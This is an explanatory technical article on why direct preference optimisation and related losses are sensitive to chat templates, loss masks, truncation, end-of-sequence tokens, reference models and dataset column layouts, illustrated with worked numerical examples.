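# Why preference-optimisation training is sensitive to dataset format, chat templates and system messages

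## How does a preference pair become something a model can be trained on?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then shifts probability towards the better response, called the chosen one, and away from the worse, called the rejected one. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a separate reward model to such comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss function, computed directly on the pairs, can replace both stages. Their method, DPO, needs no reward model and generates no text during training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF,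 Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a close relative. He regards DPO as a way to get a solid model, but not the best one.

DPO is defined on a prompt and two responses, but training files store these as named columns of text. Software written by several different parties has to convert those columns into numbers before the loss can be computed. One small example can show the whole process.

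### From a row to a string

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the manual for its open-source training library TRL, illustrates a preference pair with the question "What color is the sky?". In the example row, the "prompt" column holds the question, the "chosen" column holds "It is blue." and the "rejected" column holds "It is green." (Some datasets have no prompt column and repeat the question in the other two.) Suppose the dataset's author also wants short answers and puts "Answer in one short sentence." before the question.

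In a conversational dataset, each of these cells contains a list of messages, and each message has a role and some content. The question has the role "user" and both answers have the role "assistant". The line about short sentences has the role "system". It is a system message, an instruction placed before the conversation to set the assistant's rules or style. NVIDIA's *Data Format* guide uses the same layout, with the system message first in the list.

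Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains that language models, including chat models, continue a single sequence of tokens, so a conversation has to be converted into one before a model can process it. The chat template, a small program shipped with the model's tokenizer, first writes the messages out as one string, with markers to show who is speaking and where each message ends. The tokenizer then cuts that string into tokens.

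Different models have different templates. The one on Meta's *Llama 3* page is a good example because every part of it is visible. Each message starts with a header, which contains a header-start marker, the name of the role in plain text and a header-end marker. Two newline characters follow, then the content, then an end-of-turn marker. The full string for the chosen answer is as follows.

| Piece of the string | Source | Part of the response? |
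|---|---|---|
| Beginning-of-text marker | Template | No |
| Header for the system role, two newlines | Template | No |
| "Answer in one short sentence." | Dataset | No |
| End-of-turn marker | Template | No |
| Header for the user role, two newlines | Template | No |
| "What color is the sky?" | Dataset | No |
| End-of-turn marker | Template | No |
| Header for the assistant role, two newlines | Template | No |
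| "It is blue." | Dataset | Yes |
| End-of-turn marker | Template | Yes |

The string for the rejected answer differs by only one word. The newlines are part of the format, just as the markers are, and Meta points this out twice.

The generation prompt is the assistant header just before the answer. When someone chats with the finished model, the input string ends with this header, and the model continues from there. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. In DPO, the generation prompt marks where the prompt ends and the response begins. Whether the library adds it depends on what type of data it takes the row to be. Hugging Face shows this by applying the template of Microsoft's Phi-3 to the same question about the sky under two data types. If the row is "prompt-only", TRL's output ends with the opening of an assistant turn. If it is "language modeling",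 the output ends with an end-of-text marker and leaves no room for an answer.

### From a string to two log-probabilities

The tokenizer now cuts the string into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of common words, word fragments and punctuation. Each token has a number, and these numbers replace the text. In Hugging Face's *test dpo trainer*, a test file for DPO preprocessing, a short prompt becomes 464, 6766 and 318 plus an end marker, and the two responses become 4171 and 4077. The test caps each response at one token, so neither response has an end marker.

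The markers in the template are special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary entries that ordinary text should never produce. In the Llama 3 vocabulary, according to PyTorch, the beginning-of-text marker is token 128000 and the end-of-turn marker is token 128009. Llama 3, like many tokenizers, has a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token and an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, but Llama 3 chat replies end with the separate end-of-turn token. In the example, nine special tokens come before the answer and one comes after it.

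Next the library builds a mask, which marks each token in the sequence with a one if it counts as part of the response and a zero if it doesn't. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building and training language models, stresses that masking is separate from templating, so a correct template can still end up with a wrong mask. If the mask counts the assistant header as part of the response, the model may learn to write a header that the application inserts anyway. The end-of-turn token should be marked with a one, because the model learns where to stop only from that token.

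The model then reads the sequence from left to right and gives, at each position, a probability for the token that actually comes next. Write the full sequence as $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T$ and the mask as $m_1, \dots, m_T$. The log-probability of the response $y$ given the prompt $x$ is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \, \log \pi(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model. Prompt tokens add no terms to the sum because their mask value is zero, but every remaining term is still conditioned on them and on each marker and newline the template inserted.

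For example, suppose "It is blue." splits into four tokens, followed by the end-of-turn marker, and the model gives these five tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The logarithms add up to about −1.64. Suppose the rejected answer gets the same probabilities, except that "green" gets 0.01 where "blue" got 0.5. Its logarithms add up to about −5.55. For this one model, the pair is now reduced to these two sums.

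### The DPO loss

Before preference training, developers normally run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example responses one token at a time. Manning's textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-tuning* describes SFT as the stage at which a model learns the structure of a conversation, including its roles and markers. DPO then usually starts with two copies of the SFT model. It updates one, the policy, and keeps the other, the reference model, frozen as a baseline for comparison. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference whenever it is available, and otherwise a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, TRL uses the policy as it stood before training if the user doesn't specify a reference model.

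The loss follows from the older RLHF problem in a few steps. RLHF looks for the policy that earns the highest expected reward $r(x,y)$, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. That problem has an exact solution, written here in logarithms:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log Z(x),$$

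where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for the prompt $x$ add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues put this into the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction because both responses share the same $x$. In the sky example, the derivation therefore holds only if the software writes the system message, the question and the markers identically in front of both answers.

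What is left is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big],$$

with

$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad \Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

The symbol $x$ is the prompt, which after templating means everything up to and including the assistant header. The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "loser"). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Each $\Delta$ is a log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. It is positive if training has made the response more likely. The sigmoid function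 $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is the reward margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios (chosen minus rejected). A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model and a small one lets it move further. TRL sets $\beta$ to 0.1 by default.

At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693. Suppose that after some training the policy gives "blue" a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.5, and "green" 0.002 instead of 0.01, and nothing else changes. The chosen log-ratio is now about 0.10 and the rejected one about −1.61. The difference is 1.70, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.17, and the loss falls to about 0.61. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the probability of "green", which is also how Hugging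 Face describes typical DPO runs. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is one half at the start, grows if the policy starts to rank the pair the wrong way round, and shrinks as the margin increases.

The code for the loss is very short and takes no text as input. The loss function in PyTorch's documentation takes four log-probabilities per pair, one from each model for each response, and Lambert computes the loss from them in four lines.

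### Who decides what, and why a disagreement raises no error

In the sky example, the dataset's author wrote the question and answers, named the columns and decided whether to include a system message. The tokenizer's publisher, Meta, set the vocabulary, special tokens and format. The training library's developers chose the order of operations and some smaller details. The preprocessing code of EasyDeL, another open-source trainer, separates the prompt from the responses, applies the template and then tokenizes. It turns off automatic insertion of special tokens because the template has already added them. Libraries also differ in where they cut long examples. TRL keeps the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence by default, whereas Cerebras' *dpo data token generator* allows 2,048 for a sequence and 512 for the prompt.

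Finally, the user picks the model, the dataset and $\beta$, and can override any of the other choices, but never notices many of them. The shortest working example on Hugging Face's DPO trainer page passes a model name and a dataset name, and the trainer automatically applies the chat template to conversational data.

When these parties make incompatible assumptions, the software rarely raises an error. A tokenizer accepts any string, and if the string contains another model's role markers, it splits them into ordinary fragments, as it would any unfamiliar word. The model assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens in its vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, the 2023 version of its documentation, notes that language models have no built-in handling of roles that could detect a missing one. The summed log-probabilities are still ordinary negative numbers, and the loss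 is still an ordinary positive one. The first loss doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 0.693 for both a perfectly formatted pair and a garbled one, as long as the reference model is a copy of the policy and both models process the same tokens.

Some dataset errors stop the program. EasyDeL's template function, for example, accepts six combinations of column names and raises an error on any other. This check covers only the column names, so a row with the wrong text under the right names still passes.

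### How templates came to be stored with tokenizers

Until the autumn of 2023, much of this formatting was done by hand. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which most open models run on, tied chat formatting to the model class. Every checkpoint (a saved version of a model) in the LLaMA class therefore got the same format, whether or not its makers had trained it that way. For any other format, users had to look in the model's documentation and write the format into their own code. In a few cases, Hugging Face published the full format in a blog post to make sure users saw it.

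The formats had little in common. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), the 3 October post that introduced the stored template, shows the same greeting and reply in three formats, each used by at least one model at the time: speaker names as in an instant messenger, bracketed tags around each message, and boundary tokens around a role name in plain text. Even models with the same base could use different formats. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both descend from Mistral-7B, but they mark the user's turn with different tokens.

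The post calls a wrong format a "silent error" because it raises no exception but makes the model perform much worse. The post gives no measurements to support this claim. The company's solution was to save the format as a template in Jinja, a language for programs that generate text, and to load it with the tokenizer. It reasoned that templates and tokenizers do the same job, since both record how text was prepared for the model during training. The company had considered a simpler scheme, with a fixed prefix and suffix for each role, but found it too rigid for several existing models. A single standard format would have been simpler still, but developers had already trained important models on incompatible ones.

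Preference training spread in the same months. Lambert recalls that after the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, people took until about the fall to find data and settings that worked, with Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 as the early successes. People who adopted the method could therefore load a format with the tokenizer instead of copying it by hand, if the publisher had set one. Otherwise, the library fell back on the default for the model's class, which the post itself describes as fragile. Users could also edit the template without changing the model's weights. Hugging Face's documentation from that time shows four lines of code that change the word marking a system message, assign the new template to the tokenizer and upload it.

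## Why does a preference loss react to formatting differently from supervised fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token that the mask includes. If the mask wrongly includes the user's question, the model learns to write user questions, and if the examples end with the wrong marker, it learns to write that marker. These faults do damage, but they are easy to reason about because the model imitates whatever is in the file.

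DPO trains on the difference between a chosen and a rejected response, so formatting faults affect it differently from supervised fine-tuning. A fault that changes both responses in the same way can cancel out and have no effect on training. But if the fault changes only one response, it becomes part of that difference, and DPO trains on it just as it trains on the preference itself.

### Which tokens cancel

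The point is easiest to see with the reward margin written out token by token, as Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, write it. Each token $y_t$ of a response has its own log-ratio,

$$a_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the part of the response before that token. The margin $m$ is the sum over the chosen response minus the sum over the rejected one:

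$$m = \beta\Big[\sum_t a_t^w - \sum_t a_t^l\Big].$$

The gradient for one pair has the same shape:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l)\Big].$$

If a faulty mask counts the prompt as part of the response, the log-probability sums for the chosen and rejected responses each gain one extra term per prompt token. Each prompt token and the text before it are the same in both sums, so the extra terms are equal and cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other. Plain DPO therefore gives the same loss and update as it would with a correct mask. Supervised fine-tuning has no second sum to subtract, so the fault changes both the loss and the update.

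This result depends on how the trainer shortens long examples. If it keeps the last tokens of a sequence, a long chosen response pushes out more of the prompt than a short rejected one. The remaining prompt tokens then follow different text in the two sequences, so they no longer cancel. A trainer that keeps the first tokens, as TRL does by default, avoids this but cuts off the ends of long responses.

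Cancellation continues into the responses for as long as they agree. *TAB-PO* (2026), a method for structured outputs such as JSON, states that gradient terms cancel exactly up to the first token at which the responses differ or one of them ends. In the sky example, "It is" cancels, and the first token that contributes to the gradient is "blue" or "green". The full stop and end-of-turn marker are the same in both responses, but they follow "blue" in one and "green" in the other, so the model gives them separate probabilities and their terms need not cancel. *TAB-PO* makes the same observation about JSON punctuation and field names.

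DPO can therefore leave a formatting error uncorrected if both responses share it. Suppose that after supervised fine-tuning, a model only sometimes opens its answer with a brace, and both responses in every pair open with one. More fine-tuning would raise the probability of the brace, but DPO has no direct effect on it. *TAB-PO* adds a separate term to the loss to raise the probability of such tokens. It also points out that DPO sets no lower limit on the probability of any single token in the chosen response. Lambert shows the result in a DPO run of Olmo 1B, where the log-probability of the chosen responses can drift down even as the margin between chosen and rejected responses widens.

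### Losses in which the prompt no longer cancels

The argument above needs two sums with equal weights, and several popular alternatives to DPO don't have them. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token instead of the total, and do without a reference model. They also require the chosen response to win by a target margin $\gamma$. The loss for one pair is

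$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens that the mask counts.

In this hypothetical example, $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0. The chosen response has 20 tokens and a total log-probability of −20, and the rejected response has 60 tokens and a total log-probability of −90. The prompt has 40 tokens and a total log-probability of −120.

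| | Prompt masked | Prompt counted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen average | −20 / 20 = −1.00 | −140 / 60 = −2.33 |
| Rejected average | −90 / 60 = −1.50 | −210 / 100 = −2.10 |
| Margin | +0.50 | −0.23 |
| Loss | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The model ranks the pair correctly, but the wrong mask makes the ranking appear reversed. The prompt adds −120 to both totals, which lowers the chosen response's average more because it is taken over fewer tokens.

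The gradient also changes. Each prompt token has a weight of 1/60 in the chosen average and 1/100 in the rejected average. The difference, about 0.0067, is positive, so each update makes the user's question more likely. Each token of the chosen answer has a weight of 1/60, or 0.0167, instead of the 1/20 it would have with the correct mask. Training therefore reinforces each prompt token 40% as strongly as each token of the chosen answer. If the chosen response were the longer one, the difference would be negative and training would make the question less likely, so the direction depends on the lengths of the responses rather than on which one people preferred.

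The example assumes that the prompt is much harder to predict than either response, at −3 per token. If the prompt's average were above about −2.1, the margin would have stayed positive. If the responses were the same length, the prompt would cancel again and the fault would only shrink the margin. The example's settings also differ from typical SimPO settings. Saini and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 1.375. With these values, the fault moves the input to the sigmoid from −0.13 to −1.96.

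Some recipes average over tokens but keep the reference model. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which adapts a 27-billion-parameter model to work on bytes, divides each response's log-ratio by its length. At the first step every log-ratio is zero, so including the prompt tokens by mistake doesn't change the margin. But their gradient is unbalanced from the start, for the same reason as in SimPO.

Adding an SFT term also breaks the cancellation. Many recipes add the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen response, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the preference loss to stop that response's probability from falling. The rejected response has no matching term to subtract. If the mask includes the 40 prompt tokens in the example, they make up two thirds of the tokens that the NLL term trains. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes ORPO and CPO, two other alternatives to DPO,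 as including supervised training by design.

KTO learns from single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs. If training wrongly counts the prompt as part of the response, a desirable label raises the probability of the prompt and an undesirable label lowers it. These effects may offset each other if the same prompt appears with both labels, but KTO does not require every prompt to have both.

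Users can move between these cases without changing their data. The example command in NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* sets an SFT weight of 0.1 and turns on averaged log-probabilities, either of which is enough to remove the cancellation. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting that selects among several losses. Some of them, such as the hinge loss and the original form of IPO, use the same difference of log-ratios as DPO, so they keep the cancellation if the code sums log-probabilities instead of averaging them. A mask error that was harmless under one loss can therefore start to affect training when someone switches to another.

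### An end marker on one side only

Long responses easily create a one-sided difference. If the chosen responses run past the length limit and the rejected ones don't, the trainer cuts off the end of the chosen responses, including the EOS token. EOS then appears only in the rejected responses, which DPO pushes down. A template can also drop the token during rendering.

In another worked example, suppose the model initially gives EOS a probability of 0.9 at the end of the rejected response, $\beta$ is 0.1, and training lowers that probability to 0.001 and changes nothing else. The rejected log-ratio becomes $\log(0.001/0.9)$, or about −6.80, so the margin is 0.68 and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.41. This is a much larger drop than in the sky example, where the loss fell only to 0.61 after the model had learned to avoid the wrong colour, even though here the model has learned nothing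 about content.

If EOS instead appears only in the chosen response, its probability can rise from 0.9 to at most 1, a gain of $\log(1/0.9)$, or 0.105 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The margin can't exceed 0.0105, and the loss can't fall below 0.688. The two cases differ this much because a log-probability can't go above zero but has no lower limit.

The size of each update widens the gap. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores with a softmax function, and the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. When $p$ is 0.9, the derivative is only 0.1. It approaches one as $p$ falls towards zero, so a downward push gets stronger as it lowers $p$, while an upward push fades as $p$ approaches one. The weight on the pair, $\sigma(-m)$, reduces the updates as training proceeds, but by the end of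 the example it has only dropped from 0.50 to 0.34.

The arithmetic treats one token's probability as if it could move by itself, and it assumes that every pair has the fault. In a real run, only some chosen responses hit the limit, and the content of the responses changes at the same time. The calculation also covers only EOS after rejected text. The practical harm comes when the model becomes less likely to stop after good text too, which can happen because the same parameters produce both probabilities. How far this effect spreads has to be measured in experiments.

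Results from Lai and colleagues show that DPO can weaken the end-of-sequence (EOS) token even when every training response has one. They trained models to talk with autistic children without sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a child's wrong answer or following the child off the topic. The responses in their 912 training pairs were only about 13 to 17 characters long, so truncation is a very unlikely explanation for the results. After DPO, a model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave EOS a much lower probability at the end of the reference answer than it had after supervised fine-tuning. Its average output on their sycophancy test grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and repeated four-token sequences rose from 0.98% to 4.13%. Some of the extra length may reflect the training data, because the chosen responses were somewhat longer than the rejected ones (16.3 characters against 12.8).

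The opposite arrangement gives little protection. In *One Byte, One Token*, the chosen samples had all stopped by themselves, while the rejected ones could include samples that ran into the output cap. DPO on 4,460 such pairs reduced the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%. But mean output length rose from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens, and accuracy on 300 school maths problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. Fine-tuning the model on its own clean samples before DPO prevented this damage. The recipe doesn't isolate the effect of the end marker, because the rejected samples also differed in how much they repeated themselves. Still, the result is consistent with the 0.105-nat ceiling, since an end marker in the chosen sample adds almost nothing to the margin and so can do little to limit length.

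### Masking the format tokens

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) removed special formatting tokens, including header and termination tokens, from the DPO loss for both the chosen and rejected responses. When the loss included these tokens, models repeated themselves at the end of a response or abruptly produced termination tokens. The team hypothesised that tokens common to both responses create a conflicting objective, since the model has to make them more and less likely at the same time.

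A common token that follows the same text in both responses creates no conflict, because the two pushes cancel exactly. This is true of the assistant header directly before the answer, but not of the end-of-turn marker, which always follows text that differs. For that marker, the pushes act on separate probabilities, one after the good answer and one after the bad answer, and a model could in principle satisfy both. They interfere because the same parameters produce both probabilities and the surrounding texts are similar. Headers can also interfere if they come after the responses have diverged. This can happen in Llama 3, which allows several messages within one turn, such as a tool call and then a reply to the user.

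This reading would also explain why the team saw opposite symptoms. When two large pushes nearly cancel out, a small imbalance can make the end marker too unlikely, so the model keeps going, or too likely, so it stops too early. But the paper's section on DPO doesn't compare runs with and without the mask or report how often the symptoms occurred. The team also added an NLL term on the chosen responses, with a coefficient of 0.2, and credits it with maintaining the desired formatting, so it is impossible to tell how much of the stability came from the mask.

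Other developers adopted the practice anyway. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes the same mask on termination tokens, coefficient of 0.2 and $\beta$ of 0.1. It gives Meta's hypothesis as the reason the mask is necessary, and its account of the DPO training includes no comparison either.

More recent papers test parts of the idea. Saini and colleagues masked the most frequent token types from the DPO loss, whether or not they were related to the template. In one widely used preference dataset, 69 token types made up 55% of all response tokens and 86% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. Masking the frequent tokens made the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses less similar at every measured checkpoint. Similarity between these gradients is the kind of interference that Meta's hypothesis describes.

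Masking improved quality, but the gain depended on how many token types were masked. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, masking about 50 token types raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 50.43% to 53.06%. Masking 50 random types gave 50.18%, so the choice of tokens mattered. Masking about 25 types gave 48.15% and masking about 100 gave 42.70%, both worse than plain DPO. This suggests that shared tokens are not simply noise, because masking half as many should then have given about half the benefit. The masked types were mostly common words, punctuation, Markdown symbols and whitespace, not role headers, so the experiment supports the general idea but did not test Meta's particular mask.

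Lai and colleagues reweighted tokens instead of removing them. Their method halves the weight of tokens that the two responses share and doubles the weight of tokens that differ, but only in the rejected response. They also tried the same weights on the chosen response alone and on both responses.

| Weights applied to | Non-sycophantic responses | Average output (tokens) | Repeated four-token sequences |
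|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain DPO) | 86.81% | 17.76 | 4.13% |
| Rejected response only | 92.31% | 7.75 | 0.33% |
| Both responses | 90.11% | 11.00 | 1.41% |
| Chosen response only | 80.77% | 17.16 | 5.28% |

Cancellation between shared tokens explains the pattern fairly well. With half weights on the rejected side, shared tokens no longer cancel, and the loss pushes their probability up, much like a small SFT term. With half weights on the chosen side, the loss pushes their probability down, and the outputs are as long as under plain DPO and even more repetitive. When Lai and colleagues came close to full masking by reducing the weight of shared tokens nearly to zero, performance got worse, and they argue that shared tokens help keep the model stable. Their test set has only 182 examples from one narrow domain, so the ranking may not hold for general chat models.

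*SimpleOPD* (2026) offers a hint from outside preference training. It deals with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores each token. The student's responses kept getting longer, and many never reached an end-of-turn marker. Masking the marker and the token that closes the model's reasoning helped for a while, but later in training the share of cut-off responses rose sharply again. Masking keeps the loss from acting on the end marker directly, but updates on other tokens can still change the marker's probability through shared parameters.

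### A reference model that doesn't know the format

The reference model receives the same strings as the policy, and a format it has never seen weakens its role in the loss. PyTorch describes that role as preventing the policy from degrading during training. The ideal policy in the RLHF problem is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If the reference model answers sensibly after the assistant header, a moderate reweighting gives a policy that does too. If the header is unfamiliar, the reference distribution is only a guess at what might come next, perhaps more of the user's question, and a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to that guess. Nothing in the loss directly preserves the model's behaviour in the familiar format, because no training example uses it.

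*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies distillation with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model that has had no chat training, as a student. At the ends of responses, the student gave the chat format's end-of-turn marker a probability of about $10^{-11}$ and put most of its stopping probability on the end-of-text marker instead. A base model is an extreme case, but it is what the preference loss uses as a reference if someone skips supervised fine-tuning.

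With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO needs a reward advantage of about 0.22 over the alternatives to raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and about 2.75 to raise it from $10^{-11}$ to 0.9. In a well-formed pair, both responses end with the marker, so the pushes to raise and lower its probability largely cancel and no such advantage appears. DPO is therefore a poor way to teach a model a new format, so supervised fine-tuning has to do that first.

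The ceiling of 0.105 nats also disappears, since it applied to a model that already gave the marker a high probability. If only the chosen responses have the marker, raising its probability from $10^{-11}$ to 0.9 gains 25.2 nats. The margin becomes 2.52 and the loss falls to about 0.08, which would look like an excellent training result. This calculation again assumes that only one token's probability changes.

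Problems can also arise when the policy has been trained on the format but the reference model hasn't, for example when the policy is a fine-tuned model and the reference is its base model. Suppose the base model gives the end marker a probability of $10^{-11}$ after the chosen response and $10^{-13}$ after the rejected one, while the policy gives it about the same probability after both. The difference between the base model's two negligible probabilities then shifts the margin by $0.1 \times \log 100$, or 0.46, against the chosen response. That is nearly three times the margin gained from learning the right colour in the sky example. Using the SFT model as the reference, as Rafailov and colleagues advise, avoids this problem.

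Yang and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch in their distillation runs. The teacher gave the chat marker a higher probability, so it scored the student's end-of-text marker low. The student's probability for its own marker fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero, and it hardly ever produced the teacher's marker, so it had little chance to learn to use it. Many responses ran on to the limit of 7,168 tokens, often with the correct answer near the beginning. Letting the decoder stop at either marker made almost no difference. Adding the two probabilities together and scoring them as a single decision to stop did help. The sizes of these effects don't carry over to DPO, because it uses a different loss and treats its reference model as a baseline, whereas the teacher in distillation is a target.

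An anchor works when it comes from a model that can handle the format. In *SimpleOPD*, the student could still end its turns properly at the start of training. Penalising drift from its initial distribution cut the share of truncated responses to nearly zero, which masking the special tokens had failed to do.

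## What goes wrong when the dataset's columns are not what the trainer expects?

A preference trainer needs a prompt and two responses from every row, and it must separate the prompt from the responses. Datasets store these in several layouts. Trainers convert the layouts they support and usually stop with an error if a column is missing. Faults are harder to detect when the column names are acceptable but the text follows a different layout from the one the trainer expects.

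### The layouts in use

In Hugging Face's guide to TRL, a dataset has a format and a type. The format is what each cell contains, either plain text or a list of messages with roles. The type depends on which columns the dataset has. The table shows the types that matter for preference training and the layout OpenAI requires for its DPO service.

| Layout | Where the question is | Where the answers are |
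|---|---|---|
| Paired, explicit prompt | "prompt" | "chosen" and "rejected" |
| Paired, implicit prompt | At the start of both "chosen" and "rejected" | At the end of "chosen" and "rejected" |
| Unpaired | "prompt" | "completion", with a "label" of true or false |
| OpenAI | "messages", inside "input" | "preferred_output" and "non_preferred_output" |

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) includes a sample row from an imaginary support desk. The "input" field has a system message and a customer's question about a late gadget, and each output field has one assistant message. Because the row contains the prompt only once, both responses always share it. An implicit-prompt row contains two copies of the prompt, which can differ.

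Messages also come in two styles. Most current datasets put the speaker under the key "role" and the text under "content", while others use "from" and "value". Hugging Face advises against the second style, and TRL has a function that converts it. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* says the function replaces the two keys and renames the column "conversations" to "messages", but mentions no change to the speakers' names. Many datasets in the "from" style call the speakers "human" and "gpt", so a converted message could have the role "human". A template that copies the role into the turn's header would then produce a header the model was never trained on, without raising an error.

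The best layout also depends on the trainer. Hugging Face recommends an implicit prompt for TRL's reward-model trainer, and its August 2026 documentation still recommends an explicit one for the DPO trainer. A likely reason is that DPO needs a boundary between prompt and response, while a reward model doesn't because it gives the whole conversation one score. Anyone who reuses a reward-model dataset for DPO therefore relies on the library to find the boundary.

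### How a library finds a prompt that has no column

TRL uses the longest common prefix of the chosen and rejected columns as the prompt. It compares the two columns item by item until it finds two items that differ, and what remains in each column from that point becomes the response. EasyDeL's preprocessing file contains a credited copy of TRL's 2024 code for this.

If the cells contain messages, each item is a whole message. In the sky example, both columns have the same user question but different assistant answers, so the split falls exactly between the question and the answer.

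If the cells contain plain text, each item is a single character. If the last shared character is a space, the code then moves it from the prompt to the responses. This cleanly splits "The sky is blue." and "The sky is green.", but not pairs that first differ in the middle of a word.

| Chosen text | Rejected text | Extracted prompt | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sky is blue." | "The sky is green." | "The sky is" | " blue." and " green." |
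| "The sky is blue" | "The sky is black" | "The sky is bl" | "ue" and "ack" |
| "The sky is blue" | "The sky is blue." | "The sky is blu" | "e" and "e." |

In the last row, the shorter text ends before the code finds a difference, so the code leaves that text's final character in the response. The documentation for TRL 1.12.0 still defines the prompt as the longest common prefix. It describes the comparison in terms of conversation turns and doesn't mention the adjustment for spaces.

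The split after "bl" changes the tokens because EasyDeL's DPO trainer encodes the prompt and the responses separately, as did TRL in the version that Hugging Face's test file covers. In that file, "blue" and the space before it form a single token, number 4171. If the prompt ends in "bl", the tokenizer never receives the whole word, so it encodes "bl" and "ue" as separate fragments.

In normal use, a model generates "blue" or "black" right after "is", usually as a single token. The broken pair instead trains it to continue the fragment "bl", which it would almost never generate by itself. This training can still affect which word the model generates after "is", but only indirectly, through shared parameters.

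The same thing could happen with a refusal, where the chosen answer starts with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure". A character-level split moves the shared "S" into the prompt, so the two responses now start with "orry" and "ure". The model is then trained to finish a word that has already begun instead of learning which word to start with.

Cerebras' data generator encodes the prompt and response together, then takes the response's tokens from the end of the result. This avoids many differences between joint and separate encoding, but it can't fully repair a split between prompt and response that falls inside a word. If "blue" is one token, for example, there is no token boundary between "bl" and "ue".

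This fault should do limited damage in most datasets. It affects only plain text with an implicit prompt, and only one word per response, so nearly all of a 300-token response is normal. The risk is greatest for short responses and for pairs in which the preference depends mostly on the first word, as in the refusal example.

Even a split between words can matter. If both answers begin with "It is", a character-level split moves those words into the prompt. Plain DPO is unaffected because the shared opening tokens cancel, but a loss that averages over tokens changes. Suppose both responses in the earlier SimPO example open with the same ten tokens, with a total log-probability of −5. Moving those tokens into the prompt makes the averages −15/10 = −1.50 and −85/50 = −1.70, so the margin shrinks from 0.50 to 0.20.

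Both problems disappear if the library extracts the prompt while the data still consists of messages. Hugging Face recommends converting between dataset types before applying the chat template, and EasyDeL follows this order. This was harder in older versions of TRL. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset formats*, most trainers in version 0.11.4 accepted only plain text, so users had to apply the template to conversations themselves, and any later extraction had to work on characters.

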